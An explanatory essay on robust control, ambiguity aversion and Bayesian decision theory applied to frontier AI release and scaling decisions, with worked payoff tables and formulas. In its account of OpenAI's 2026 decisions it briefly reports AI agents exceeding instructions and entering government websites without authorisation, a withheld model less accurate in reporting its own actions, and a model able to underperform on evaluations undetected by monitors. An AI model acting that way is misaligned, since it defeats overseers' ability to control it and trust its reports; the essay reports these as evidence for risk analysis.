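# Robust Control and Ambiguity Aversion in Decisions to Scale and Release Frontier AI Models

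## The release decision and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Robust control is a method for choosing a policy as if an opponent could distort the best available model of the world, subject to a limit or a penalty on the distortion. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known odds over options with unknown odds. Economists and decision theorists use both ideas to study decisions that have to rest on probabilities when the decision-maker does not trust any single set of them.

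The developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current AI capabilities) face that difficulty each time they finish a model or plan a larger one. The harm that worries them most is a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of control over AI systems, and it has no track record from which to estimate its probability. Test results, expert opinion and argument provide some evidence about that probability but do not determine it, and a regulator who reviews the same evidence cannot determine it any better.

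### What a developer can do with a model

Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers. The developer can then train the model further, use it only inside the company, release it in stages, release it fully, publish the weights, or withhold the model. These options differ in how many people gain access and how easily the developer can change the decision later.

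Further training makes a model more capable and can change its behaviour in unplanned ways, so the decision to scale raises many of the same questions as the decision to release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on a model called Astra but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

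Internal use can also be risky, because a company's own staff may give a model access to code, computing power and internal systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists precautions for this stage, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to limited users, or with limited functions, before widening access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. A developer can also release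 one model as two products with different safeguards. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic's Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 but runs with fewer safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

In a full release, all ordinary customers can use the model, usually on computers the developer controls. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and opened it the same day to several classes of subscriber and to outside developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A developer can still add restrictions to a model it hosts, or withdraw it. It can do neither once it has published the weights, because anybody can copy them and run them out of its sight. In 2025 OpenAI delayed a downloadable model to run extra safety tests, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight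 Model Launch* noted that the company could not retract the weights once released. Holding a model back keeps every other option open, but people go without whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

### OpenAI's halt of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Jain also said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done during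 a task (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The week before, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont reported a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reported a cancellation. Later events favour cancellation, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after seven weeks, and Rojas names GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, as its predecessor.

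Nobody outside the company could say how dangerous the withheld model was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, backed the decision and added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said more generally that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation.

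Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety framework, its written policy on which dangers it assesses and what it must do about them. OpenAI released that model with stronger safeguards, but then held back a successor because of how it behaved. The OpenAI overview of GPT-6 Astra reports test results and protective measures but gives no probability of catastrophe. So a developer can decide without stating such a number, but the decision still implies some view of how likely a catastrophe is and how uncertain that view is.

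### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Doubt about a catastrophe can enter at several points, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent have given the points separate names. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, use "risk" for unknown outcomes with known probabilities. "Ambiguity" is their word for not knowing what weight to give to each of several probability models. "Misspecification" means that a model gives flawed probabilities in some unknown way. (A probability model is a description of how likely each outcome is, and has nothing to do with the AI model that a developer wants to release.)

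The standard formula for the value of a decision *d* shows where each kind of doubt sits:

V(d) = Σₘ π(m) × [ Σₓ ℓ(x | m) × U(d, x) ]

Here *x* is an outcome, U(d, x) is the payoff of decision *d* when *x* occurs, ℓ(x | m) is the probability of *x* according to probability model *m*, and π(m) is the weight on that model. The sum in square brackets accounts for risk by averaging payoffs under one model, taking its probabilities as correct. Ambiguity is doubt about the weights π, while misspecification is doubt about ℓ itself. No choice of weights can correct misspecification, because every model on the list may share the same error. Someone who only maximises V(d) acts with full confidence in both π and ℓ.

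In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This count gives a usable frequency for further tasks of the same kind, so the remaining uncertainty about them is close to pure risk. But the flag rate does not determine the probability of catastrophe. One analyst may treat the flagged cases as unrelated slips that monitoring will catch, and another may treat them as signs of a stable tendency that will cause damage once the model has wide access. The test data fit both accounts, so a decision-maker with only those data faces ambiguity between them.

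Both analysts, however, assume that a model behaves in use much as it does under test. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. If a model did this unprompted, every estimate based on its test scores would be wrong, and probably too low, which would be a case of misspecification. The evidence that this happens is limited, because the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and because GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in the company's other evaluations.

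Hansen and Sargent describe two trade-offs in making decisions under doubt, and they do not conclude that doubt should always make a decision-maker cautious. Someone who considers only the best guess may naively ignore bad possibilities that deserve attention, but focusing only on bad possibilities may lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. The second trade-off is between acting now and waiting to learn more. They warn that waiting can do so much harm that some action now is the prudent course.

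### Ellsberg's two urns

A choice devised by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the American research institute RAND, suggests that the distinction between risk and ambiguity matters in practice, because people with vague beliefs do not always act as if some probability were the right one. *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns with 100 balls each. Urn I contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. You name a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if the colour matches and nothing if it does not.

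Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But they prefer betting on red from Urn II to betting on red from Urn I, and they also prefer Urn II when betting on black.

No single probability fits these answers. Let *q* be the probability that a person gives to drawing red from Urn I. Choosing Urn II for the bet on red implies that *q* < 0.5, and choosing it for the bet on black implies that 1 − *q* < 0.5, so *q* > 0.5. The urns differ in the quality of the information about the odds. The size of the prize and the person's attitude to gambling do not matter, because all the bets have the same two payoffs. Fear of the worst outcome does not explain the answers either, since any of the bets can end with nothing.

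Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical choices to colleagues, several of them leading decision theorists, and let them reconsider. A small minority preferred Urn I for both colours, which is equally hard to reconcile with a single probability. Others, such as the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, gave consistent answers or said that they would. But a number of people kept to their choices after seeing the contradiction, including L. J. Savage, whose own axioms are the best-known argument for deciding on one probability. Many later laboratory experiments have confirmed the preference for the known urn. The case for a single probability depends on whether people are right to choose this way, which these experiments do not establish.

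Ellsberg's account of ambiguity fits frontier AI well. He says ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information, and that it can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts. The results of research and development are one of his examples. He also reports that drawing one red ball and one black from an urn with an unknown mix of colors hardly changed people's preference for an urn with a known mix. A developer may likewise have thousands of test results and still face wide disagreement about what they imply.

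A single release decision cannot show whether a developer that holds a model back dislikes ambiguity or simply assigns one high probability to disaster. The urn bets can distinguish these explanations only because the same person bets on both colours. OpenAI's halt of GPT-6.1 Astra is compatible with either explanation.

### A release decision in numbers

A small example with illustrative numbers lets us compare decision rules on the same problem. A developer has finished a frontier model and can release it fully, release it in stages, or hold it. With probability *p*, the model has a flaw that could allow a catastrophe. Payoffs are scaled so that fully releasing a model without the flaw is worth 1.

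| Option | Payoff without the flaw | Payoff with the flaw | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | −999 | 1 − 1000p |
| Staged release | 0.6 | −99.4 | 0.6 − 100p |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected payoff, which weights the two payoffs by their probabilities. It is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−999) = 1 − 1000p for full release and (1 − p) × 0.6 + p × (−99.4) = 0.6 − 100p for staged release. Staged release secures 60% of the benefit of full release and exposes the world to a tenth of the damage.

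Full release is best when *p* is below about 0.00044, staged release is best between that value and 0.006, and holding is best above 0.006. The first threshold is where full and staged release are equally good (1 − 1000*p* = 0.6 − 100*p*), and the second is where staged release and holding are equally good (0.6 − 100*p* = 0). Full release and holding are equally good at *p* = 0.001, but staged release is better than both there.

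The developer's point estimate of the probability, the figure it would use if it had to treat one as true, is 0.0003. Its experts consider anything from 0.0001 to 0.01 plausible, a hundredfold range comparable to the spread among expert estimates of AI catastrophe. The probabilities in this range form the ambiguity set, the set of probability models that the decision must take into account.

| Value of p | Full release | Staged release | Hold | Best option |
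|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (bottom of the range) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.0003 (point estimate) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Staged release |
| 0.01 (top of the range) | −9.00 | −0.40 | 0 | Hold |

At the point estimate, full release beats staged release by only 0.13, and this lead disappears if the true probability is about one and a half times the estimate. At the top of the range, 33 times the estimate, full release does worse than staged release by 8.6.

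The example leaves out a lot. Holding has a payoff of zero whether or not the flaw exists, which assumes that a withheld model does no harm inside the company and that no rival releases something similar. The payoffs are fixed, although a real developer would be unsure of them too. The developer also decides only once and learns nothing from the first stage of a staged release. The table omits misspecification. If the experts have all overlooked the same route to catastrophe, the true *p* may be above 0.01.

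The decision is hard even in this simplified form, because the plausible range spans both switch points and each of the three options is therefore best for some probability that the developer cannot rule out. The right choice depends first on whether the developer may reduce the range to one number and, if it may not, on how much weight to give the top of the range.

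## The case for deciding on a single probability

One long-standing view is that the developer should settle on a single value of *p*, however unsure it feels, and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Decision theorists call this maximising subjective expected utility. "Subjective" means that the probability expresses the decision-maker's own judgement, so it does not need to be based on a record of past catastrophes. People who take this view usually call themselves Bayesians.

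### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived probabilities from rules about preferences. The central rule is the sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy now, even though he does not know who will win.

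In the formal version, if two options have the same result whenever some event fails to occur, a preference between them should depend only on what happens if the event does occur. Changing the shared result should therefore make no difference. Ellsberg's paper has a second example of what this forbids, using a single urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

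| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B, because they know the chance of red, and prefer D to C, because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. But A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D. Without the yellow column, C is the same bet as A, and D is the same bet as B. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

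Savage combined this principle with six other postulates. One of them requires a person to be able to rank any two options consistently, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates behaves as if they assigned a single probability to each event and a single utility to each outcome, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. He also proved that only one set of probabilities fits such a person's preferences.

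Bets can reveal those probabilities. Suppose a developer can choose between two bets with the same prize. It wins the first if its model has the flaw, and the second if it draws the one winning ticket out of 1,000. If it prefers the lottery, its *p* is below 0.001. It can find *p* by changing the number of tickets until it has no preference between the bets.

The theorem hardly restricts what the probability is. A developer that puts *p* at 0.0003 and another that puts it at 0.01 can both satisfy every postulate. Some critics reject the postulate called the sure-thing principle, and others reject the postulate that a person must be able to rank every pair of options, even with thin evidence.

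### The odds implied by a choice

A developer that trusts its point estimate of 0.0003 releases the model fully, because the expected payoff is 0.7, compared with 0.57 for staged release. If its estimate were 0.001, it would release in stages, and at 0.01 it would hold.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to infer *p* from a developer's decision. Holding is best only if *p* is at least 0.006, or about 1 in 167, which is twenty times the point estimate. A developer that accepts the payoffs and holds the model therefore acts as if *p* is at least that high, even if nobody in the company has written down a number. A Bayesian would ask it to explain why the flaw is so likely and what the analysts who estimated 0.0003 missed. A developer that chooses full release would also have to defend its estimate, since that choice implies that *p* is below about 1 in 2,250.

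Outsiders can infer a developer's probability from its decision only if they know the payoffs. Holding would also be right at *p* = 0.0003 if a catastrophe were more than twenty times as bad as the example assumes. The developer might also hold because it expects to learn something by waiting. If it states its numbers, outsiders can see which reason it is relying on.

Stating probabilities also reveals inconsistencies between decisions. Suppose a company holds back a model as if *p* were 0.01 but sets its budget for internal safeguards as if the same flaw had a probability of 0.0003. It is then willing to pay 33 times as much to remove the danger by holding back the model as by adding safeguards, and could get the same safety for less money by shifting some effort to safeguards. Regulators can also compare a single probability with a numerical cap on hazard, and the developer can revise it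 using Bayes' rule.

### Wald's result

The statistician Abraham Wald reached a related conclusion in the 1940s without relying on Savage's postulates. He started from the idea that one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) report that researchers essentially agree on discarding dominated options when identifying them takes no effort or expense.

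Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule is either a Bayesian rule or a limit of Bayesian rules. A Bayesian rule maximises expected payoff for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The conditions hold, for instance, when there are finitely many states and options and the decision-maker may choose at random between options. Limits can be needed when there are infinitely many states.

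A fourth option in the release example shows how this works. Suppose the developer could also make a restricted release, worth 0.3 without the flaw and −60 with it. Neither staged release nor holding dominates this option, because staged release is better only if there is no flaw and holding is better only if there is one. But tossing a coin between them dominates the restricted release, with an average value of 0.3 without the flaw and −49.7 with it. No value of *p* makes the restricted release best, because it beats holding only if *p* is below 0.005 and beats staged release only if *p* is above 0.0076.

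Wald's result also applies to many cautious choices. A planner who judges each option by its lowest expected payoff between *p* = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.01 will hold the model, and so will a Bayesian who believes *p* is 0.01. If the decision-maker can randomise and the set of probabilities has no gaps, a worst-case choice is generally also the best choice for some probability in the set, often a pessimistic one. The Bayesian can then ask what evidence supports that probability.

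The worst-case planner can fairly answer that the pessimistic probability is a by-product of the rule, not a belief, but this creates a problem when one planner makes several decisions. Suppose the developer could also build a repair tool that costs 1 and earns 1,000 if the flaw exists. The worst case for the tool is that the flaw is unlikely. At *p* = 0.0001 the tool loses 0.9 on average, so the planner does not build it. No single probability fits both decisions, because refusing the tool implies that *p* is below 0.001 and holding the model implies that it is above 0.006.

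The planner ends up with 0 whether or not the flaw exists. Releasing the model in stages and tossing a coin to decide about the tool would have averaged 0.1 without the flaw and about 400 with it, so that plan dominates the planner's choices. A planner who applies the worst-case rule to both decisions together can avoid this mistake. Wald's result therefore counts against worst-case reasoning mainly when people apply it case by case, as companies and regulators often do.

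Wald's result does not help the developer choose between 0.0003 and 0.01. Full release, staged release and holding are all undominated, and each is best for some *p*. Dominance also depends on the list of states. As Dominitz and Manski point out, decision-makers have to specify that list in advance, and the theory covers only "known unknowns".

### Averaging over the range

A Bayesian who is unsure of *p* can decide on one number and still account for the whole range by giving each possible value a weight. In the release example, only the weighted average matters, because every expected payoff is linear in *p*.

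Suppose the developer gives weight *w* to the most pessimistic experts, who put the probability at 0.01, and the remaining weight to an estimate of 0.0003. The average is 0.0003 + 0.0097*w*. Full release is best when *w* is below 1.5%, and staged release is best when *w* is between 1.5% and 59%. A developer that gives the pessimists a 5% chance of being right should use a probability of about 0.0008 and release in stages.

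So a developer can be much more cautious than its most likely estimate would justify without being averse to ambiguity. If its own average is higher than 0.0003 but it uses 0.0003 because that is the most common expert answer, it makes a mistake by Bayesian standards too.

### How analysts produce the numbers

Analysts usually build a probability of harm out of smaller estimates. They describe a causal chain from an AI system to a harm, estimate each link from data or expert judgement, and combine the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, in a project led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI. For each kind of attack, they multiplied four factors to get the expected damage per year:

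number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They first estimated the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Finally, they ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values for all the factors to produce a distribution of total damage.

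For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their differences and estimate again. Each expert gave a best guess and a confidence interval, following a four-step procedure that the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends for reducing overconfidence. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, which let them produce estimates on a larger scale.

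The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models' estimates of the quantities were often lower than the humans', and their answers expressed more certainty. In seven of the nine scenarios, the results indicated that AI systems of the time increased the total risk. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

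Other researchers ask experts about catastrophe directly. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi survey of 272 experts, the panel put the probability of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. These estimates are for the whole world on its current course. A developer needs to know how much one release adds to the risk, which it cannot work out from the survey without a causal model.

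### What the risk models leave out

Researchers from SaferAI, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and other organisations held a workshop with 22 experts on the weaknesses of such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts can model only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so many of their estimates may be lower bounds. The missing harms could easily change the decision in the release example. Staged release is better than full release if the scenarios behind the estimate of 0.0003 make up less than about two-thirds of the true risk.

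Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single underlying ability decides all five. Modelling these links properly takes a lot of work, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

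Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, so there are no records to check the models against, as there are for floods. Small changes in uncertain inputs can also change the result greatly, so Jackson and colleagues warn against overconfidence in point estimates. They suggest testing parts of a model rather than the whole, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

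The workshop leaned towards using several models and comparing or averaging their results. Averaging suits the Bayesian view, and weather forecasters do it by giving more weight to models with better records. Nobody can weight models of catastrophe that way, because none of them has a record. Jackson and colleagues add that the right estimate depends on its use. Lower bounds may be enough for ranking safeguards, since two models can give different figures for total damage and still show the same safeguard working best. For setting a limit on risk, they think analysts may need upper bounds, so a single central estimate may not be enough.

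*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to fill in the missing scenarios. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. Under the proposal, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and separate insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the result to its overall estimate, publishes it and commissions another story.

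American terrorism insurance already works partly like this. In one official exercise, insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. But the exercise covers only losses, and for AI the frequency is probably harder to estimate.

The overall estimate adds up frequency times average loss for every catastrophe that has happened or that someone has imagined. An analyst who skips the exercise and notices only a fraction π of an imagined risk misses (1 − π) × frequency × loss. Carpenter and colleagues prove this by comparing the analyst's figure with their own estimate rather than with the truth, so the scheme improves accuracy only if the underwriters' numbers are reasonably good. They keep the underwriters separate from the writers so that a frightening but implausible story can get a frequency close to zero. They accept that writers will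 have blind spots, and the total leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Their model also assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker.

### The record of AI forecasts

There are no past catastrophes to test expert judgement against, so the nearest evidence of its quality is how well people have forecast other things about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts underestimated progress by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

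Some of the misses were very large. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close for most benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench. That miss matters for risk estimates because SaferAI's cyber models use Cybench scores as an input.

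These forecasts concern capability and revenue, and their errors do not directly show how wrong forecasts of catastrophe would be. A developer can test what a model can do before deciding whether to release it, so poor capability forecasts matter more for decisions to scale. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Capability has therefore progressed faster than people expected without every effect being larger than expected.

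A release decision also depends on how much the release itself would change the chance of catastrophe, which is harder to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If companies release only the models they think are safe, released models will have few accidents, but this will not show that releasing a withheld model would be safe.

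Forecasters can correct errors that all go in one direction. Todd identified two mistakes in his reasoning by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He could do this because results kept coming in. Someone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe gets no such feedback in time to use it.

### Incredible certitude

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysts regularly express certainty about predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he examines the incentives for researchers to report single figures, and concludes that doing so has some appeal in limited contexts but should not be general practice.

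A Bayesian might reply that a distribution over *p* expresses uncertainty honestly. Dominitz and Manski do not accept this defence in their own field, the analysis of missing data, because researchers there commonly have little credible basis for choosing one distribution over another. The release example has the same difficulty. Suppose the experts' range ran from 0.0001 to 0.02, and they gave the developer no reason to favour any distribution over that range. If the developer weights the range evenly, the average is about 0.01 and it holds the model. If it gives equal weight to each doubling of *p*, the average is about 0.004 and it releases in stages.

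But a range is also an assumption. Somebody has to decide that 0.01 is plausible and 0.02 is not, and a cautious rule can be very sensitive to that decision. Murray and colleagues also defend publishing specific numbers because experts can then find exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish an estimate for others to criticise, but a weaker reason to act on it as if it were true, and Murray and colleagues do not recommend that for their own figures.

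Weaker assumptions are easier to defend, but they may not settle the decision. Dominitz and Manski would have a decision-maker discard dominated options first, and they accept that there is no uniquely best way to choose among the rest. In the release example, no option is dominated, so a developer that will not put weights on the range needs another rule to choose among all three.

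## The case for guarding against the worst plausible model

A developer that will not put weights on its range of probabilities can judge each option by its worst result across that range. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) formalized this idea and gave axioms for it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Hansen and Sargent arrived at a related rule from control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system and keep it stable.

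### The maxmin rule

The maxmin rule gives a decision *d* the value

V(d) = min over m in C of [ Σₓ ℓ(x | m) × U(d, x) ]

C is the ambiguity set. As before, ℓ(x | m) is the probability of outcome *x* under probability model *m*, and U(d, x) is the payoff. For each option *d*, the planner calculates the expected payoff under every model in C and keeps the lowest. The planner then chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. This rule doesn't use the weights π(m) that a Bayesian would put on the models.

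In the release example, C contains every value of *p* from 0.0001 to 0.01. The expected payoffs of full release and staged release are lowest at *p* = 0.01, where they are −9 and −0.4. The lowest expected payoff of holding is 0, the highest of the three, so the developer holds the model.

This result depends only on the top of the range, not on the point estimate of 0.0003 or on how many experts agree with it. The developer would release in stages if the top were between about 0.00044 and 0.006, and fully if it were lower.

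Wald's worst-case rule is much harsher than the maxmin rule. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) discusses a simple version in which the planner assumes that the worst state will occur, however unlikely the evidence makes it. Full release would then be worth −999 and staged release −99.4, and the developer would hold even if every expert put *p* at one in a billion. Watson and Holmes call this "extreme pessimism". The maxmin rule avoids it as long as evidence can remove probabilities from the set.

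### Two axioms about hedging

Two of Gilboa and Schmeidler's six axioms separate their rule from Savage's. Both concern mixtures, in which a coin flip or other chance device with known odds determines which of two options a person gets.

Uncertainty aversion requires that when someone is indifferent between two options, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either alone. Most people have no preference between the colours when they bet on Ellsberg's Urn I. If they toss a fair coin to choose the colour, they have a 50% chance of winning no matter what the urn contains. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Each bet alone guarantees only a 40% chance of winning, while the coin guarantees 50%, the same as a bet on Urn II. A Bayesian who thinks red and black equally likely gives each of these bets a 50% chance of winning, and so gains nothing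 from the coin.

Certainty independence is a weaker form of the usual independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never change their order. A maxmin planner cannot accept the usual axiom, as the repair tool from the previous section shows. The tool costs 1 and earns 1,000 if the flaw exists. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the developer gets the tool or whichever release option it has picked.

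| Option | Expected payoff | Lowest value over the range |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0.6 − 100p | −0.4 |
| Half hold, half tool | −0.5 + 500p | −0.45 |
| Half staged release, half tool | −0.2 + 450p | −0.155 |

Holding beats staged release, but mixing each option with the tool reverses the order, because the tool helps in exactly the case where staged release does harm. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the usual axiom ignores this kind of hedging. Their version requires the order to stay the same only when the third option has the same payoff in every state. Mixing each option equally with a sure payoff of 10 gives lowest values of 5 for holding and 4.8 for staged release, so holding stays ahead.

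The other four axioms are standard. The person ranks all options consistently, has no sudden jumps in preference, never prefers an option that is worse in every state, and is not indifferent among all the options. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies all six axioms exactly when they rank options by lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities (one with no gaps and with its end points included). Only one such set fits the person's preferences.

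The set C reflects the person's attitudes as well as the evidence, just as Savage's single probability does, so a developer cannot use the theorem to show that 0.01 is the right place to stop. Gilboa and Schmeidler also interpret C as the set of distributions that a statistician considers possible, in which case their axioms provide a foundation for Wald's criterion.

The dispute with the Bayesian is over whether the coin toss in Urn I has any value. The toss has none if a person's 50% estimate for red is as good as a known 50%. Defenders of the toss point out that it gives the same chance of winning even if the estimate is wrong.

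### An opponent who pays to distort the model

Hansen and Sargent's planner starts with one reference model that it distrusts, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's starts with a set of probability distributions. To find out where a plan is fragile, Hansen and Sargent's planner imagines an opponent who changes the model's probabilities to make the plan do badly. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) explain that the opponent is a device for working out bounds on how a plan will perform. The planner need not believe that such an opponent exists.

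Let r(x) be the probability of outcome *x* under the reference model, and u(x) the payoff of some fixed decision. The opponent replaces r with another distribution *s*. Without any restraint it would put all the probability on the worst outcome, which is Wald's harsh rule again. So the opponent has to pay for the distance between the two distributions, measured by relative entropy:

R(s‖r) = Σₓ s(x) × log[ s(x) / r(x) ]

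Relative entropy is zero when *s* and *r* are the same, and grows as they move apart. The penalty parameter θ sets the price per unit, so the value of the decision is

V = min over s of { Σₓ s(x)u(x) + θR(s‖r) }

To find the best distortion, consider the effect of moving a little probability from one outcome to another. At the minimum, no such move can lower the total. This means that u(x) + θ log[s(x)/r(x)] must be equal for all outcomes. Solving for s(x), and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

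s(x) = r(x) × exp(−u(x)/θ) / E[exp(−u/θ)]

where E is the average under the reference model. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The opponent multiplies each probability by a factor that is larger for worse outcomes, and a low θ makes the factors more unequal.

Putting the tilted distribution back into V completes the derivation. Its log ratio to the reference model is −u(x)/θ − log E[exp(−u/θ)]. Multiplied by θ and averaged over *s*, the first part cancels the expected payoff, and what remains is

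V = −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)]

The planner can therefore value an option using only the reference model and θ, without searching through other models. When θ is very large, distortion is penalized so heavily that V is effectively the ordinary expected payoff. When θ is close to zero, V approaches the worst payoff possible under the reference model.

### The release decision with a penalty

The reference model in the release example has *p* = 0.0003. With only two outcomes, tilting multiplies the odds of the flaw by exp(gap/θ), where the gap is the difference between an option's good and bad payoffs. The gap is 1,000 for full release and 100 for staged release. The values are then

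Full release: V = 1 − θ log[1 + 0.0003(exp(1000/θ) − 1)]

Staged release: V = 0.6 − θ log[1 + 0.0003(exp(100/θ) − 1)]

Holding has no gap for the opponent to exploit, so it is worth 0 at every θ.

| θ | Value of full release | Distorted p for full release | Value of staged release | Distorted p for staged release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.70 | 0.0003 | 0.57 | 0.0003 | Full release |
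| 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | 0.0003 | Full release |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.0008 | 0.57 | 0.0003 | Staged release |
| 100 | −202 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.0008 | Staged release |
| 20 | −837 | almost 1 | −0.27 | 0.04 | Hold |

Full release is best when θ is above about 1,460, staged release is best between about 22 and 1,460, and holding is best below about 22. Staged release is best over a wide range because its potential loss is a tenth of full release's, and the effect of tilting grows exponentially with the loss.

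At θ = 1,000, the developer values the options almost as if *p* were still 0.0003 but a loss of 1,000 counted as about 1,718 and a loss of 100 as about 105. Mild distrust of the reference model therefore barely affects staged release but is enough to rule out full release.

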